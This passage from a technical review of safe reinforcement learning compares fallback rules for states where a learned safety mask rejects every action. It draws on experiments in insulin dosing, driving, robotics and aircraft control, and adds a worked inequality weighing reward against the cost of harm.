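| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 66.3 | 13.3 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 66.6 | 20.3 |
| Planner that tracks hidden states | 74.4 | 11.6 | 56.9 | 10.0 |

The risk-gated controller kept blood sugar in range longest for both adults and adolescents, but adults spent about twice as long with low blood sugar as they did with PPO, which has no safety mask. The differences between methods are small compared with those between patients. Under the risk-gated controller, time in range had a standard deviation of 12 points among adults and 16.5 among adolescents.

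In two simulated navigation tasks, the controller had a lower safety cost than PPO but also earned less reward. In the first, it earned 5.4 with a cost of 37, while PPO earned 11.4 with a cost of 110. In the second, it earned 10.9 with a cost of 106, while PPO earned 25.2 with a cost of 278. The controller had the highest ratio of reward to cost in both tasks, but both its costs were above 25, the benchmark's usual limit and the figure Liu and colleagues use to normalise cost. Another method reduced the cost in the first task to 5.7, but its reward was slightly negative.

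### How much of the result comes from the fallback

The fallback may have chosen a large share of the insulin doses. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted risk with a risk computed from the patient's next glucose reading, so the predicted risk must be for the dose the patient received. It was above 0.25 in 47.6 per cent of steps. If the selection rule, including its fallback, chose every dose, the patient could receive a dose with a risk that high only when every dose failed the test, so the fallback would have chosen nearly half the doses.

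The controller also has fixed rules that withhold insulin when glucose is low or falling, and these may account for some of those steps. The fixed rules and the minimum-risk rule probably often agree. In the paper's theory, risk means the chance of low blood sugar, so the smallest dose is normally the least risky. The minimum-risk rule then does much the same as a backup plan that suspends insulin, though the two could differ if the predictor also counted high blood sugar as a violation.

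The ablations measure the effect of changing the history length, the risk threshold, the number of Q-functions or the size of the risk penalty, but none isolates the effect of the fallback. Lowering the threshold makes fully masked states more common, but it also changes which doses pass in all other states, so that test mixes two effects. An ablation of the fallback would replace it with the highest gated value or a zero dose and keep everything else fixed. The theory doesn't cover the fallback either, because it rests on the assumption that some dose always passes.

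Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar fallback for simulated driving. When the agent proposes an action that fails the safety test, the program takes the action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. The test's threshold is the remaining safety budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and the program lowers it in dense traffic. With a budget of 10 for 40 steps, the threshold starts at 0.25 per step. If the car uses 9 in the first 20 steps, the threshold drops to 0.05. An action that would use 0.1 of the budget passes at the start but fails after the drop, so a car that has driven riskily is more likely to have every action masked.

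The method reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent over four driving tasks. Tomashevskiy compared it only with the same agent without a safety filter, so the result does not separate the effect of the fallback from that of the filter. The proof that every executed action meets the threshold assumes that such an action always exists. The shielded car also came closer to other vehicles or road boundaries than the unshielded one in all four tasks, even though it collided less, so minimum distance and collision risk are evidently not interchangeable as measures of safety.

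### Ranking actions by long-term safety

The action with the lowest risk in the next few minutes may lead to a state with no safe continuation. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, rank actions by a long-term safety value instead. They train a second Q-function on a safety reward, which is between 0 and 1 for each safe step and grows with the distance from danger. The penalty for entering an unsafe state at step t is

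−1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

Dividing the penalty by γᵗ cancels the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a fixed penalty of 10 for a violation at step 22 would shrink to about 1, while the safety rewards before it could add up to 9. A dead end would then have a positive value. The growing penalty is about 102 at that step, so it is worth 10 after discounting and outweighs the rewards. If the Q-function is exact, the best safety value is therefore positive wherever the agent can stay safe and negative in a dead end.

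The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's safety value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value, even if every action falls short of the threshold. In a dead end, the penalty before discounting is the same whenever the violation occurs. Discounting makes a later penalty count less, so the rule favours actions that postpone the violation. The delay gives other people time to react, but it doesn't make the harm less severe.

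Sue and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the agent safe if it starts in a safe state and the safety values are exact. Under those conditions some action always passes at a threshold of zero, so the proof does not apply to states where every action is masked. In practice they raised the threshold to allow for errors in the learned values. A higher threshold can mask every action in a state that is still safe, and choosing the action with the best safety value is a sensible response there.

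In a test of the filter, a simulated car had to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden circle. Over ten runs, the unfiltered car averaged a return of 46.4 but was safe in only 1.7 per cent of episodes. The filtered car was safe in every episode, with a return of 7.1. Two other methods were also always safe, with returns of 2.8 and −2.1.

A second test used a real silicone limb with four possible commands. The filter kept the limb within 30 degrees of vertical, although the training simulator was typically off by about 15 degrees. Neither test compared the substitute action with another fallback. Sue and colleagues warn that training the task and safety policies separately can cause deadlock when their goals conflict strongly.

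### Why ranking needs a more accurate predictor

A mask only has to place each action on the correct side of a threshold, but a fallback has to rank the rejected actions correctly. For example, in the poisoned-water task in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, once it is too late to swap the water, the agent can only let the person go without water (a grade of 0.2) or poison them (a grade of 0).

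Suppose the network estimates these grades as 0.01 and 0.29. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so the mask correctly rejects both actions. But Balogh's fallback then permits only the action with the highest estimated grade, so the agent hands over the poisoned water. Every error must be below 0.3 to guarantee the right labels, and below 0.1 to guarantee the right order as well.

In five runs where the estimates were accurate enough, Balogh raised the agent's reward for its own task from 2 to 60 per step. The rate of harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum, as intended, because the reward can only decide between actions tied for the highest grade.

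Balogh's grades have an advantage over probabilities in a dead end because they rank harms by severity. If one action were certain to lead to going without water and the other to being poisoned, a predictor of "any violation" would score both at 100 per cent, and the minimum-risk rule could choose either.

Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk favours actions whose risk the predictor has underestimated, just as taking a maximum favours overestimated Q-values. If two actions both have a true risk of 30 per cent, the one with the noisier estimate will more often get a very low score. Adding an uncertainty margin to each estimate before comparing them would reduce this effect.

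### When the highest-value action beats a backup

The choice between the highest-value action and a backup plan depends on the reward at stake, the difference in risk and the cost of harm. Let Q_max be the highest Q-value and V_b the expected task reward if the backup takes over. Let p_max and p_b be the corresponding probabilities of harm, and L the loss from harm in the same units as the reward. Neither Q_max nor V_b includes that loss. The expected results are

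highest-value action: Q_max − p_max · L,

backup plan: V_b − p_b · L,

so the highest-value action is better when

Q_max − V_b > (p_max − p_b) · L.

Suppose Q_max = 10, V_b = 2 and L = 1,000. The action is worth 8 more than the backup plan, so it is better only if p_max − p_b is below 8/1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. If L were 100, the limit would be 8 percentage points.

The same comparison works between two masked actions. In the lift example, going east is worth 1.8 points more than going south, but its risk is 19 percentage points higher. East is therefore better only if L, the loss for knocking someone over, is below about 9.5. That is less than the reward for one delivery, and any reasonable L would be higher, so south is better.

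In the example with a loss of 1,000, the designer has to measure a difference in risk of less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues' predictor had an average error of about 0.55 points, but they measured it against their own risk formula, not actual harm. The critics that Keswani and colleagues tested missed 12 to 26 per cent of hazards on the tasks where violations occurred. With errors of that size, the designer could not tell whether the inequality holds.

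The risk of the backup plan also has to be estimated, because it is rarely zero. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection and brakes in front of a human driver. The probability of a rear-end collision is high even if the vehicle brakes no harder than a person would.

A designer can also include the backup in the list of actions. In *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), an agent either leaves an aircraft autopilot's commands unchanged or makes one of six small changes to them. The program always permits leaving them unchanged, so the set of permitted actions is never empty. If every change fails the test, the autopilot stays in charge, but its commands are not necessarily safe.

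### How likely a dead end is

The risks in the inequality depend on why the mask rejected everything. Suppose 2 per cent of states are dead ends and the mask rejects every action in 95 per cent of them. It also rejects every action by mistake in 1 per cent of the other states. Out of 10,000 states, the mask rejects everything in

- 200 × 0.95 = 190 dead ends, and
- 9,800 × 0.01 = 98 other states.

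The probability that a fully masked state is a dead end is therefore 190/288, or about 66 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common a condition is with how reliably a test detects it.

A high probability of a dead end does not by itself favour the backup. In a dead end, p_max and p_b are both 1, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the backup helps only if it makes the harm less severe. Suppose the backup reduces the loss from 1,000 to 950 and earns the same reward as the highest-value action in a dead end. In the other states, suppose both are safe and the highest-value action earns 8 points more.

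| Dead ends among all states | Dead ends among fully masked states | Expected gain from highest value | Expected gain from backup | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 0.34 × 8 = 2.7 | 0.66 × 50 = 33 | Backup |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.91 × 8 = 7.3 | 0.09 × 50 = 4.3 | Highest value |

If the backup cannot reduce the damage, the highest-value action is better in both rows. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a backup that can reduce it, for a humanoid robot performing acrobatics. The robot continues the manoeuvre if it is likely to succeed. Otherwise it gives up the manoeuvre and tries to stay upright. If that is also likely to fail, it switches to a policy that limits the damage from falling, and it cannot switch back during the same manoeuvre.

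The 66 per cent figure is an average over all states. If the robot is in an unfamiliar place where the mask wrongly rejects each of five safe actions with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it rejects all five in 59 per cent of safe states. If dead ends are no more common there than elsewhere, they make up only about 3 per cent of the fully masked states in that place. This seems to favour the highest-value action, but the Q-values are also least reliable in unfamiliar places. If the robot can stop safely, stopping also has the advantage that the robot can resume when the scores fall, whereas it cannot undo a collision.

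### What experiments compare

The most direct comparison of fallbacks comes from continuous robot control. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm carrying objects past a charged battery. A metal object that comes close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. Their filter predicts the next three steps and rejects any movement that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. They changed only the response to a rejected movement, and ran 192 matched episodes for each response.

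| Response | Tasks completed | Episodes with hazard | Movements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Small correction to the movement | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First permitted candidate close to the original | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreating completed nearly three times as many tasks as holding still and was at least as safe. An arm that holds still stays close to the terminals, where the task policy may propose the same movement again, which probably explains why the filter rejected ten times as many movements. The last two responses stay close to the movement the task policy proposed. They left far more hazards than retreating did, and the small increases in completed tasks were not statistically significant.

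Retreating resembles the minimum-risk rule, because the arm moves in the direction that gains the most clearance. Holding still is a fixed backup. The other two responses favour the task, as the highest-value rule does, but they still look for a movement that passes a safety test. Some movement usually passed, so the experiment does not reproduce a fully masked state. In 9 per cent of interventions using the small correction, no direction gave the required improvement, so the arm held still. Cao and colleagues do not report the outcomes of those cases separately.

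Retreating also worked better than holding still with a second policy and task. With a filter that kept the object 10 millimetres from each terminal, a hazard occurred in 9.4 per cent of episodes when the arm held still, the same as without a filter. Retreating reduced this to 6.2 per cent.

Designers can also apply the minimum-risk idea to a choice among backup plans. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several evasive manoeuvres in parallel for a car approaching an obstacle on a slippery road. A manoeuvre chosen in advance can be the wrong one for the lane that is free. At 10 metres per second, the car failed in none of the trials when it could choose among braking and lane changes to suit the traffic, while every controller with a single fixed fallback failed in at least 14 per cent of trials.

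None of these experiments compares all three options for states where a learned mask rejects every action: taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking the one with the lowest predicted risk, or using a predefined backup. A fair test would give all three the same agent, mask and starting states, and would report results separately for dead ends, strict thresholds and false alarms. Without such a test, the following comparison rests mainly on the arguments and examples above.

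| | Highest Q-value | Lowest predicted risk | Backup plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms are false | Best if the actions are equally safe | Gives up reward because of noise in the scores | Interrupts the task needlessly |
| Risks differ but all exceed the threshold | Often takes a risky shortcut | Good if the scores rank the actions correctly | Good if its own risk is lower |
| Dead end | Adds no harm if all outcomes are equally bad | Helps only if the scores reflect severity | Helps if it limits the damage |
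| Knowledge required | Accurate Q-values for masked actions | Risk scores accurate enough to rank rejected actions | The backup's risk in the current state |
| Typical failure | Follows an untrained value or a harmful reward | Takes an action whose risk it underestimates | Runs in conditions the designer did not check |
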